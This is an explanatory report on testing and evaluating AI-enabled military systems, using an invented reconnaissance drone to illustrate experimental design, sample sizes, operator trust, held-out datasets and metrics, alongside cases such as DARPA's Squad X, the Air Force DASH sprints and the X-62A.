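Suppose the odds of success are 9 to 1 on a clear day, night halves them, and fog divides them by three. The model then predicts success rates of 82 percent on a clear night, 75 percent on a foggy day and 60 percent on a foggy night, even if the troop has never flown in fog at night.

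Statisticians say that such a model "borrows strength", because every trial at night helps to estimate the effect of night in all weathers. The drone model has only nine numbers to estimate, a baseline and eight effects, instead of 108 separate rates. The team can also include joint effects for pairs of conditions, but including every pair adds 25 numbers, and the test must then contain enough of the right combinations to estimate them.

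### Why learned models strain the assumption

The figure for the foggy night depends on the assumption that fog does about as much harm at night as by day. If the detector relies on edges by day and on headlights at night, fog might blur the edges a little but scatter the headlights into a glow the detector can't use. The true rate on a foggy night might then be 20 percent.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) explains why testers have usually been able to use sparse designs. When engineers test an aircraft, they know from aerodynamics which factors determine its flight, so they can test near the edges of its safe range and infer what happens between them. Their main uncertainty is in the measurements. With a black-box AI system, testers must also consider whether the factors they varied are the ones that drive its decisions. A detector that seems to handle desert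 and farmland may be responding to the colour of the road.

Porter and colleagues conclude that testers must either try every situation, which is rarely possible, or understand the system well enough to generalise from the situations they tried. The less they understand it, the more similar a new situation must be to the tested ones before they can safely predict how the system will behave. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to obtain a model of how the system makes decisions and check that model before relying on it. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow with a large neural network, and a contractor's claim to trade secrets can make it harder.

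Performance may be irregular even within a single level. The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment warns in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine-learned systems often respond chaotically to small changes in their input. The drone team defined fog as visibility below one kilometre. The detector may work well when visibility is 900 metres and find nothing when it is 300, yet both count as fog. Combinatorial designs require the team to divide conditions into levels like this, but the mathematics doesn't determine where the boundaries should go.

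However, the success rate over many vehicles can change smoothly even when the detector's response to a single image does not, because odd errors on individual frames may average out and the operator may correct some of them. To check this, the team can leave a few combinations out of the regression, predict their success rates, and then fly them. If the regression predicts 80 percent and the troop succeeds in 8 trials out of 20, the shortfall is far too large to be explained by chance, and the team should stop relying on the regression's other predictions for similar conditions.

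### Finding the factors that matter to a model

Testers can also experiment on the model itself to find out which factors belong in the design. Laura Freeman's team at Virginia Tech did this with satellite images of aircraft, as described in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's DOT&E-sponsored report *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The team chose five factors: image resolution, landscape type, hour of the day, season, and the satellite's viewing angle from vertical. It then trained 31 copies of a small object detector on training sets of the same size, each of which left out one level of a factor.

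The researchers tested the detectors on images with and without the missing level and analysed the results with logistic regression. Leaving out levels of resolution, landscape or hour significantly affected both precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall. Season affected only recall. Lanus and Freeman report that viewing angle affected neither measure. As a check, the team had included a factor with random values, which had no significant effect.

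For the drone, these results support adding image resolution to the factors and testing in more than one season.

The experiment tested detectors without operators or missions, and it left out only one level at a time. The same procedure for the drone would need 13 models to leave out each level in turn and 67 to leave out every pair. The report acknowledges that the number soon becomes unmanageable and suggests using covering arrays or other designs to choose which levels to leave out.

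Some evidence suggests that combinations of factors matter as well as single factors. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to classify images of planes in Southern California that did worse when moved to Northern California, while a model moved in the opposite direction did not. The northern images covered a larger share of the feature pairs in the southern images than vice versa, a difference of 10 percent. With only two regions, though, another difference between them could explain the result.

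When a team cannot identify the troublesome conditions in advance, it can use an adaptive design, which starts with a few widely spaced combinations and then adds trials where errors are frequent or results vary most. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends this for electronic warfare systems that use AI, since a test campaign at a specialised facility may last only a few weeks and yield a couple of thousand runs. The drone team might begin with the 36 combinations and then fly its remaining trials on foggy nights. Before testing starts, it should write down the rule for adding and stopping trials, because otherwise it could stop as soon as the figures looked good.

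### Average success and the mix of conditions

An adaptive design deliberately flies more often in hard conditions than the unit will, so its raw average does not estimate success in service. Suppose the troop reports 98 percent of vehicles in time in easy conditions and 38 percent in hard ones. If 90 percent of missions meet easy conditions, the average in service is 92 percent. If hard conditions rise to 40 percent of missions because the enemy has learned to move in fog, that average falls to 74 percent. A test that split its trials evenly between easy and hard conditions would show 68 percent.

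The remedy is to estimate the rate in each condition and then weight it by how often the unit expects to meet that condition. Anyone who expects a different mix of conditions can change the weights without another test flight. A commander who fears that the enemy will attack only in hard conditions should use the 38 percent rate for those conditions.

This also affects how the team should divide its trials. If it matched 200 trials to the expected missions, only 20 would be in hard conditions. With eight successes in those 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. With 38 successes in 100 trials in hard conditions, the range would narrow to about 28 to 48 percent. The estimate for easy conditions would be less precise, but a decision is unlikely to depend on whether the rate there is 97 or 99 percent.

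### Repeated trials

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, meaning that the chance of success in one trial is the same whatever the result of another. Trials on the same sortie, or flight, usually break this assumption because they share a crew, the weather, and perhaps a smear on the lens. If the operator is tired, several reports in a row may be late.

Analysts measure this similarity with the within-sortie correlation, which is 0 if trials on the same sortie are no more alike than trials on different sorties, and 1 if all trials on a sortie always have the same result. With m trials per sortie and a correlation of r, each trial counts as about 1 / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent trials. Suppose the team flies 10 sorties with 20 trials each, and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 trials count as about 42 independent trials.

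If all 200 trials succeeded, an analyst who treated them as independent would report a lower bound of 98.5 percent. Because trials within a sortie are correlated, the 200 are equivalent to only 42 independent trials, and the bound is about 93 percent, which is below the brigade's standard. Adding vehicles to each sortie would barely help, because at this correlation ten sorties cannot be equivalent to more than 50 independent trials. Spreading the same 200 trials over 40 sorties would make them equivalent to about 111.

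Weather is an even harder problem because it rarely changes within a sortie. If only three of the ten sorties meet fog, the team has only those three to compare with the sorties in clear air, however many vehicles drive past. An unusually poor crew on one of the three could distort the comparison, so the team needs sorties on more foggy days.

Repeating exactly the same input shows only how much a system's output varies for that input. The drone's detector will probably give the same output each time it processes the same recording, so 200 replays of one video amount to a single trial. A planning assistant built on a large language model may answer the same question differently each time, so repeating the question shows how much its answers vary but gives no information about how it answers other questions.

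O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, proposes test designs for LLM-enabled assistants, which DoD's AI manual leaves out. Her factors include the user's experience, the wording of the question and the format of the documents the assistant searches. She suggests asking questions in pairs, for instance with and without a typing error, so that testers can more confidently attribute a change in the answer to the error. To measure consistency, testers repeat a question and record how many different answers they get and whether each is acceptable. Ten different but sound summaries may be harmless, but alternating between a safe and an unsafe route is a problem. O'Brien concedes that even a simple assistant has too many factors to test all of them, so evaluators must choose the ones that matter most to the users' tasks.

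Independence is harder to defend for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and the assumptions behind them, including the assumption that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. In an agent, an early variation carries over into later steps, and the agent may retain information from one run to the next. The average result can still be about right while the stated uncertainty is too small, as with the drone's 200 trials.

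### What testers can say about untested conditions

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research nonprofit that advises the Pentagon and employed Porter and colleagues, has also argued that sampling cannot be enough for autonomous systems. Such a system combines data from several sensors into a changing picture of the world and works out possible actions itself. The institute considers the resulting range of situations too large to test exhaustively, and too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

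No design can give that guarantee, but the objection applies most to predictions for particular untested combinations, such as the 60 percent on a foggy night, because these depend on regular effects. If the team instead draws 59 independent trials at random from the expected missions and all succeed, the 95 percent bound on the average holds even if the detector behaves erratically from one situation to another.

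That bound applies only if future missions resemble those from which the team drew its sample, and an enemy can make sure that they don't. The bound can also hold even if the system always fails in a small group of situations. If these make up 1 percent of missions, 59 random trials will miss all of them 55 percent of the time. The team therefore needs deliberate tests of dangerous combinations of conditions as well as a random sample.

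A common reply to the objection is that testers should combine evidence from several sources. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center has developed Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental and operational data. These methods start from earlier evidence and update it with new results. Suppose the drone's detector completed 30 developmental trials without a failure, and the analysts count each as half an operational trial. Those 30 trials would replace 15 of the 59 operational trials, leaving 44 to fly. The weight of one half is a judgement, and it may be too high if engineers operated the screen. Simulation can add cases that the team cannot stage, but it needs to be checked against real flights.

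Gaps remain even with more evidence, so testers also have to describe them. Richard and colleagues find that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, though narrower claims remain possible, such as one limited to a defined set of missions. The drone team can limit its claims in the same way. After flying the 36 combinations, it can report measured results for those and mark its figures for the other 72 as predictions. It can add that it tested foggy nights only over farmland, that fog occurred on three days, and that it made no flights over snow. A commander in a snowbound town would then know that the test had not covered those conditions.

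## Early, repeated tests of the design and the concept of employment

The sampling plans for the drone assume that the detector, the screen and the way the troop works stay the same throughout the trials. During development, all three are still changing. Developers use early tests to find out what to change next, while they can still retrain the model, redraw the screen or rewrite the concept of employment.

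For the drone, the concept of employment would specify who watches the video, how many feeds one person watches, whether the operator may report a vehicle without asking the troop leader, and what the troop does in fog. These choices and the design affect each other. If a new model raises fewer false alerts, one operator can handle more feeds, and if the troop can spare only one operator, the screen has to be simpler. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense notes that developers revise learned models repeatedly and may have to revise the concept of employment as well, just to maintain performance. It therefore suggests measuring how each new version of a model affects the intended use of the system. A programme that leaves this until the operational test risks costly rework.

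These early tests need real users. Instruction 5000.89, in an extract published by the Department of Defense (2023), calls for developmental tests in which operators work through whole scenarios in a controlled environment. Testers use these tests to collect data on the interface and to reduce the risk in later operational testing.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

Any concept of employment depends on what the machine communicates to its operator, when and how. Testers can measure a basic feature, such as the delay between a vehicle's appearance and the flag on the screen, without an operator. They need people at the screen to learn whether operators act on the flag, and the Department of Defense warns that this may require dedicated facilities.

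Some concepts of employment make the operator a *runtime monitor*, who watches the system as it works and steps in when it goes wrong. Testers then have to measure how quickly the necessary information reaches the operator, and check that the monitoring still works when the operator is overloaded, tired or bored. A night watch over an empty valley, with one vehicle appearing in the seventh hour, would probably produce boredom, which a half-hour demonstration cannot.

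The guidebook next covers *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust it too little. In the drone trials, testers would count the false alerts an operator accepts and the correct alerts the operator rejects. They need both counts because an operator who accepts every alert never rejects a correct one.

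Trust varies between people, and in the same person over time. The concept of employment can deal with this through training or by restricting who may operate the system. Design matters too, because users may respond more uniformly to one design than to another. Suppose operators overall report 80 percent of vehicles on time with either of two screens, but individual operators range from 75 to 85 percent with the first screen and from 50 to 98 percent with the second. An army that cannot hand-pick its operators should choose the first.

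*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts of a system, which here include the user. For example, drone crews might discover that flying lower reduces false alerts, and fly so low that the enemy hears the drone. The Department of Defense expects designing around emergent behaviour to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. It asks testers to characterise such behaviour when it occurs and keep the data throughout development, because a long record helps refine both the design and the concept of employment. One bad episode can also destroy well-calibrated trust that users have developed over many good ones.

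Finally, testers can measure the quality of the interaction between the person and the machine. Proposed metrics, which supplement the mission results, cover whether the two share the same view of the situation, whether they cooperate, and how they divide the work. Two crews may each report 80 percent of vehicles in time by day, one by working with the detector and the other by ignoring it and searching by eye. The team could tell only from the interaction data that the second crew will probably struggle at night.

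The concept of employment also affects how much users need to understand about the technology. An operator who checks every alert by eye needs to know less about the detector than one who is authorized to forward its alerts unchecked. The Department of Defense ties users' understanding of the technology to its principle that AI should be traceable. It ties the principle that AI should be governable to a practical test of whether people can control the system under realistic conditions.

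### One cycle with the drone

In this invented cycle, a scout troop first tries the drone over a town, with one operator watching four feeds. Forty vehicles drive through. The detector flags 36 of them, but the troop reports only 20 in time. For 11 of the other 16, the logs show that the flag disappeared before the operator looked at that feed, because the software removes a flag when the vehicle passes behind a building.

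The detector found these 11 vehicles, so retraining the model would not help. The developers change the screen instead. Each flag now leaves a still picture in a list until the operator accepts or rejects it, with the vehicles nearest the brigade at the top.

In the second trial, the detector again flags 36 of 40 vehicles, and the troop reports 27 in time. No flag disappears, but the list keeps growing. The still pictures have cut the time to check an alert from 20 seconds to 15, but checking the town's 240 false alerts an hour on four feeds still takes the whole hour and leaves no time for real vehicles or the radio.

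Looking for a better model might take months, so the developers first try changing the concept of employment. They test 20 vehicles with two feeds and 20 with three. The detector flags 18 in each group. The troop reports 17 in time with two feeds and 16 with three, a difference that could easily be chance. However, in the second hour with three feeds, the operator starts to accept alerts without opening the pictures, and false reports rise from 2 an hour to 9, while they stay at 2 with two feeds.

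The team therefore writes a rule that one operator may watch two feeds over towns and four over open desert, where false alerts are much rarer. If the troop has only one trained operator on each shift, it can now watch half as much of a town as before, so it must either add a second operator or leave some approaches unwatched. The next trial should examine that choice.

### How an operational test differs

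Over the whole cycle, the troop reported 80 of 120 vehicles in time, or 67 percent. This average is not a useful estimate of performance in service because it combines results from two screens and three workloads. But the developers learned from each trial what to change, which was its purpose.

| | Early test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What should we change in the model, the screen or the concept? | Can a typical unit carry out its mission with the system? |
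| Maturity of the article | A component, prototype or unfinished version | The production version or a close equivalent |
| Who tests | Developers and the programme office, ideally with real operators | An independent agency, with trained, typical users |
| Choice of conditions | Wherever the team expects trouble or can learn most | A planned sample of the range of conditions |
| Freedom to change the system between runs | Wide | Almost none |
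| Statistical claim | Often only that a fault exists or that one version looks better | A success rate with its uncertainty, for the conditions sampled |
| Decision served | What to build or try next | Whether to produce or field the system |

In an early test, testers can look for weak spots and stop as soon as the designers have learned enough. The drone team could have ended its first trial after a dozen vehicles, once it saw the flags disappear. In an operational test, testers have to keep the configuration fixed and follow the sampling plan so that the results apply to the system units will use and the conditions they will face.

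For programmes under the test director's oversight, the 2020 test policy, reproduced in Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, requires the test agency to present its test concept at least 180 days before the test and deliver the detailed plan at least 60 days before. Once the test begins, testers normally need the test director's agreement to depart from the plan. They may adapt a run already under way, and they set rules in advance for routine changes such as weather delays.

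*Operational assessments* lie between the two kinds of test, because the operational test agency conducts them while the system is still in development. An *early operational assessment* supports decisions during the design phase. It typically examines whether the programme is identifying the limits that real operations place on the design, developing the intended capabilities and reducing its risks. For the drone, the agency could watch the second trial and report that one operator cannot keep up with four feeds over a town, early enough for the programme to redesign the screen or plan for another operator.

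A later operational assessment can include dedicated field trials as well as results from developmental tests that were operationally realistic. Under the 2020 policy, a major programme generally needs at least one such assessment before initial production, and the agency may combine it with a training exercise. Officials can use the assessment to judge whether the system is on course, but any answer to a critical operational issue remains provisional while the design can still change. For urgent programmes under oversight, an operational assessment is usually the test that precedes deployment, so troops may receive a system on the basis of provisional evidence.

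### Eight Marines and a sensor

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, tried out AI and robots with infantry in its Squad X programme. In one experiment, developers trained a robot's AI sensor to recognise people by having Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. According to Phil Root of DARPA, all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped. Root gave this account to Paul Scharre, whose book is the source for Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

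If the eight approaches were independent trials, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the evasion rate is 69 percent. They probably weren't independent, because the Marines in each of two pairs used the same trick. Counting each pair as one trial leaves six trials and lowers the bound to 61 percent. Both figures apply only to those tactics against that version of the sensor. Neither estimates how often real attackers would evade it, because the Marines were not under fire, and few soldiers would somersault across 300 metres if they were.

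The trial also tested the sensor without the squad it was meant to protect. Root recalled that the Marines under the box giggled the whole time, so a sentry beside the robot might well have heard them. A critical operational issue would be whether the squad and its sensor together can detect an approach in time.

The game was, however, an excellent early test. In one day, the developers got a list of movements missing from their training data and a reason to pair the sensor with a person who listens. Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, another reason to treat it as a finding about one prototype.

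In Squad X, too, users worked out a concept of employment as they went. In field trials that DARPA (2018) described, Marines learned more with each run about how ground and aerial robots could support them. By the end, according to Root, one squad with the robots could complete a mission that would normally take a platoon, a unit of about three squads. That is a programme manager's judgement, and part of the gain must have come from practice. These caveats hardly matter to the developers, who wanted to find a good way to use the robots, and the Marines seem to have found one.

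### Planning sprints with battle managers

The US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and the battle managers tried them in simulated combat. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which four company teams and one Air Force team worked on the single step of deciding which actions against a given target or other object are possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools. They then used the new software in similar but not identical scenarios, and helped the developers refine it during the event.

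Average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it was without the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the crews always worked without the software first, when half of them should have started with it. But practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, so the developers had good reason to continue.

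Seven teams took part in the second experiment, which concerned the choice of weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the tools' plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, and he said that two weeks left no time to build in all the checks.

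Subtle errors make the volume of output a problem for the concept of employment. If a person needed only ten seconds to check each option, checking 6,000 would take almost 17 hours. The developers therefore need to find out how many options a battle manager can use and how the software should choose them.

The Air Force also reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Early tests should find improvements like this. But the higher figure is an estimate made after the fact, and the team would need to test the changed algorithm on new problems to confirm it.

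In her official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, while the tools took less than a minute. Operators who were sceptical at first came to trust the software more, and one described some of its output as "about 80% solutions".

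Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents. The software had the same briefing, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted the briefing's spreadsheets and translated its text into a form the tool could use.

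The headline figure also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, which favours the machines. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The experiment was therefore a weak check on the kind of sensor error Claude had described after the second experiment.

The 97 percent figure is still strong evidence that software can produce sound plans quickly from well-prepared data, which makes the tools worth developing. It does not settle whether an ordinary staff would plan better with them in a real headquarters. Ohlund said that none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

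Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment in which vendors and operators could see performance figures for each trial immediately. This speeds up development, but it also lets vendors adjust their tools to the trials, so an evaluator would need scenarios that the vendors had not seen.

### An F-16 reprogrammed almost daily

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software can fly while a safety pilot sits on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the aircraft's first AI flights, in December 2022. Four developers each supplied their own software. On each sortie, the team tested the software in several situations, varying the starting conditions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons. The team met no major problems, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently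 than it had in simulation. The team used the results to revise the software quickly.

DARPA also studied the pilots, in separate flights with two-seat L-29 jet trainers. Researchers used cockpit sensors to record pilots' physical responses for signs of whether they trusted an AI to handle the dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Calibrated trust is a design problem here because a pilot who keeps checking on the AI has less attention for anything else.

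The team later flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the flights took place in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, and that developers reprogrammed the AI nearly every day.

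This pace suited a development programme, but it limits what the flights can show about the intervention rate. Even if one unchanged version had flown 21 independent dogfights without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent. Because the system changed almost daily, no version flew close to 21 times. The flights did establish that a machine-learning system could fly a real fighter in a dogfight, because that required only one version to succeed.

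The work has since moved to standard F-16s with an add-on kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. When DARPA (2026) announced the new flights in July 2026, programme manager James Valpiani said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of war.

### The dispute over merging the tests

*Integrated testing* means that developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, so that one test event can serve both. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the test director's office, DOT&E, goes further and calls for measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Operational testers would join programmes early, help to write testable requirements, and collect relevant data as soon as possible. They would also use results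 from contractors' tests and from the first usable versions in the field. The aim is to field systems faster and find faults while they are cheap to fix.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) makes a similar case for early testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). It found that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in 2019. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" and traces many delays to unrealistic plans, though programmes often blame problems discovered in testing. Troops learn about a weapon's limitations from late testing, but it does little to get them a better weapon sooner.

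GAO drew its recommendations from companies that develop products in short cycles with constant feedback from users. Pentagon-wide policy required only software programmes to describe such cycles in their test strategies. Officials in nearly half of the eight weapon programmes GAO examined had not asked testers for advice when drawing up the acquisition strategy. Air Force test officials told GAO that, in the past, they usually didn't share findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs. This practice is too slow for developers who update an AI model every week.

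*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Navy was the only service to reject a recommendation outright. The recommendation was that test plans include agreements with end users on how testers would get continuing feedback from them. Navy officials told GAO that user feedback often comes from operational testing, but by then the design may be too far advanced to change cheaply.

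GAO presents good evidence that policies and programmes leave testers and users out of early decisions. It did not measure whether weapons tested earlier performed better in the field, and its audit does not support abolishing the final independent test. GAO says integrated testing may reduce the scope of that test, a more modest claim than the test director's.

The main objection to a full merger is that it threatens testers' independence. A tester who spent a year advising on the drone's screen may find it hard to report that the screen doesn't work. Testers who depend on the programme office for data may also see only what it chooses to share. The policy that Defense Acquisition University reproduces bars a contractor that helped to develop a system from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it in operational tests. Close daily cooperation makes it harder to keep developers and evaluators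 separate, especially for a test director's office whose staff the Secretary of Defense ordered cut in May 2025.

Merging also makes it easier to tune a system to its test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the drone's software on the same 50 vehicles, and each version has a true success rate of 70 percent. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will score about 82 percent on average by luck alone. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score will overstate its success rate by about 12 points, even without intending to mislead anyone.

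The 2020 policy allowed programmes to combine tests with training and exercises, but warned that this "inherently increases the risk that a significant problem will not be discovered". A programme that held no further operational test before fielding would typically need more testing afterwards.

Early involvement is still worthwhile, and it need not compromise the evaluator's independence. Operational testers can attend early trials, point out unrealistic conditions and report faults the same day. A separate group in the agency can then plan and judge the final test, using scenarios the developers have not seen. This takes more staff than a full merger but keeps most of the gain in speed.

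### When early data may count

Early data can help resolve a critical operational issue if testers know exactly which configuration produced them. For the drone, the configuration is the version of the model and the screen, the camera, and the rules the crew worked under. If the developers later change something, they have to show that the change could not have affected the result. They could plausibly show this for a new carrying case, but it would be hard to do for a retrained detector.

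The conditions also have to be realistic. Ordinary scouts with the training that units will receive should operate the system, and the vehicles should move as an enemy's would. A trial with an engineer at the screen may still measure how often the detector flags vehicles, but not how often a troop reports them in time.

Finally, the developers must not have tuned the system on the same data. The trial with two feeds fails this condition because the team chose the rule based on that trial, so the 17 timely reports out of 18 flagged vehicles may partly reflect luck. The team should freeze the configuration and the rule, then run new flights with different vehicles and another crew. Before those flights, the test agency should declare that they will count whatever the result, so that nobody can later select only the good days.

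How far early data can replace a dedicated operational test also depends on the system. For defence business systems, such as payroll software, Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)* reproduces a policy under which evaluators mainly use data from integrated tests instead, if a risk analysis supports this. For programmes under oversight, the test director should approve the approach. A reconnaissance drone needs much more new evidence from the field, because enemy movements and fog are harder to reproduce in a test than the conditions in a payroll office.

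Early failures can help testers plan the operational test even when the data cannot count toward its results. The disappearing flags are not evidence against the new screen, but the operational test plan should include a test for the overload that occurred with four feeds over a town. A commander short of operators may well break the two-feed rule, and the testers should find out what happens then.

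## Tests on held-out data and in simulation

New flights with new vehicles and another crew are the best check on a frozen configuration, but they are slow and expensive. Testers can check the detector alone much more cheaply by running it on held-out data, which here means stored images that its developers have never seen. They can also build a simulated valley and run thousands of approaches through it overnight.

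### Four datasets and who may see them

In its manual on AI-enabled systems, DoD distinguishes four datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers, and testers on request | |
| Validation | Check how the learning is going and adjust its settings | Developers, and testers on request | Same population |
| Test | Measure the capabilities and limits of the trained model | Developers and testers | May come from the same population |
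| Independent test | Judge operational performance and how well the model generalises | Testers only | No items in common, and some new kinds of input |

Developers are not allowed to use the training data to evaluate operational performance, because a model can score well on those images by memorising them. Validation images are a fairer check at first, but developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on them, so the score gradually comes to overstate performance. The shared test set lets both sides measure performance on the same data, but its scores can also become inflated if developers run many versions on it and keep the best.

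The independent test dataset is the only one withheld from developers. The test agency maintains it with a *trusted agent*, whom the programme manager appoints jointly with the testers, and DoD wants it to become more comprehensive over time. The manual is unclear about who has access to the test datasets. In one passage, developers and testers share them, while in another the agencies are to "withhold and reserve" them. The second passage presumably refers to the independent datasets, and a programme should specify this in its contract.

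The independent set can be kept secret and still be too easy a test. In its guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense describes the common practice of reserving 10 to 30 percent of the available data for testing and dividing that portion between the developers and outside testers. It advises checking that the portions are statistically similar. If the drone developer's 200,000 images include no farmland under snow, a random tenth of them won't either. The detector could then score 95 percent on images its developers had never seen, and the testers still wouldn't know how well it works over snow-covered farmland.

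DoD therefore requires the independent set to contain both familiar kinds of input and *out-of-distribution* samples, which are unlike the training data. The set must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as a half-blank video frame, because units will meet them in service.

Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar scenes separately. Suppose a detector finds 855 of 900 vehicles in familiar scenes and 55 of 100 in unfamiliar ones. Reporting only the overall recall of 91 percent would hide the 55 percent recall in unfamiliar scenes, which worry the testers most.

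With video, the rule against common items allows one frame in the training set and the next in the independent set, even though both show the same truck a thirtieth of a second apart. Testers can avoid this by putting all the video from a flight, or preferably from a location, in the same set.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

A detector that decides whether an image contains a vehicle can be right or wrong in two ways each. It can flag a vehicle that is there (a true positive) or one that isn't (a false positive). It can also stay silent over an empty scene (a true negative) or miss a vehicle (a false negative). Three common metrics combine these counts:

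- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all images
- precision = true positives ÷ all images flagged
- recall = true positives ÷ all images that contain a vehicle

Accuracy is the easiest metric to misread. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent. It would be right 99.99999 percent of the time but would never give a warning.

Precision depends heavily on how common the targets are. Suppose the drone's detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning it flags one in twenty images with no vehicle. A benchmark has 1,000 images, 100 of which show a vehicle. The detector flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 empty images, so its precision is 90 ÷ 135, or 67 percent.

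Over the real valley, perhaps one image in a hundred shows a vehicle. Among 10,000 images, the detector flags 90 of the 100 with vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 without. Precision falls to 90 ÷ 585, or 15 percent, although neither the detector nor its error rates have changed. Accuracy actually rises slightly, from 94.5 to 95 percent. If *b* is the share of images that contain a vehicle, the general formula is:

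precision = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

To keep precision at 67 percent over the valley with the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.45 percent. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore does not carry over to a mission in which targets are rare. Testers need the two error rates and a mission-based estimate of how often vehicles will appear.

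They also need to convert the false-alarm rate into work for the operator. If the detector examines one image a second, a rate of 5 percent produces about 180 false alerts an hour on each feed. The 60 false alerts an hour that overwhelmed an operator with four feeds over a town would be a rate of 1.7 percent, which looks harmless in a table of results.

Developers can usually trade recall for precision by changing how confident the detector must be before it raises an alert. Some combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. A detector with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60 percent precision and 90 percent recall. But the first misses four vehicles in ten and the second misses one in ten, a difference that would probably matter to a brigade commander. The Department of Defense wants testers to check with the system's intended users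 that the chosen metric reflects what they value.

### Unfamiliar conditions

The detector's recall and false-alarm rate often change outside the benchmark because the new images differ from those in the training set, a difference engineers call *distribution shift*. The calculation for the valley assumed that both rates stay the same. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists changing landscapes, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software among the causes. Models also cannot reliably identify inputs unlike their training data, so the detector may give no warning that its answers can no longer be trusted.

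A detector can perform much worse on datasets it was not trained on. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports tests of a detector that looks for drones in thermal images. The researchers trained each copy of the detector on one dataset and tested it on all the others. On the CST dataset, the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong, rose from 3 percent with training on CST to 76 percent with training on other data. Detectors trained on greyscale images scored below 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a dataset that shows heat in false colours. Detectors trained on the false-colour images did considerably better on greyscale ones.

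The colours may explain part of that asymmetry, but the datasets also differ in camera position and scenery, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. It did expose faults that a tester could look for, such as detectors consistently mistaking aircraft for drones. A detector could also suddenly lose a target and fail to find it again when the camera automatically readjusted its contrast.

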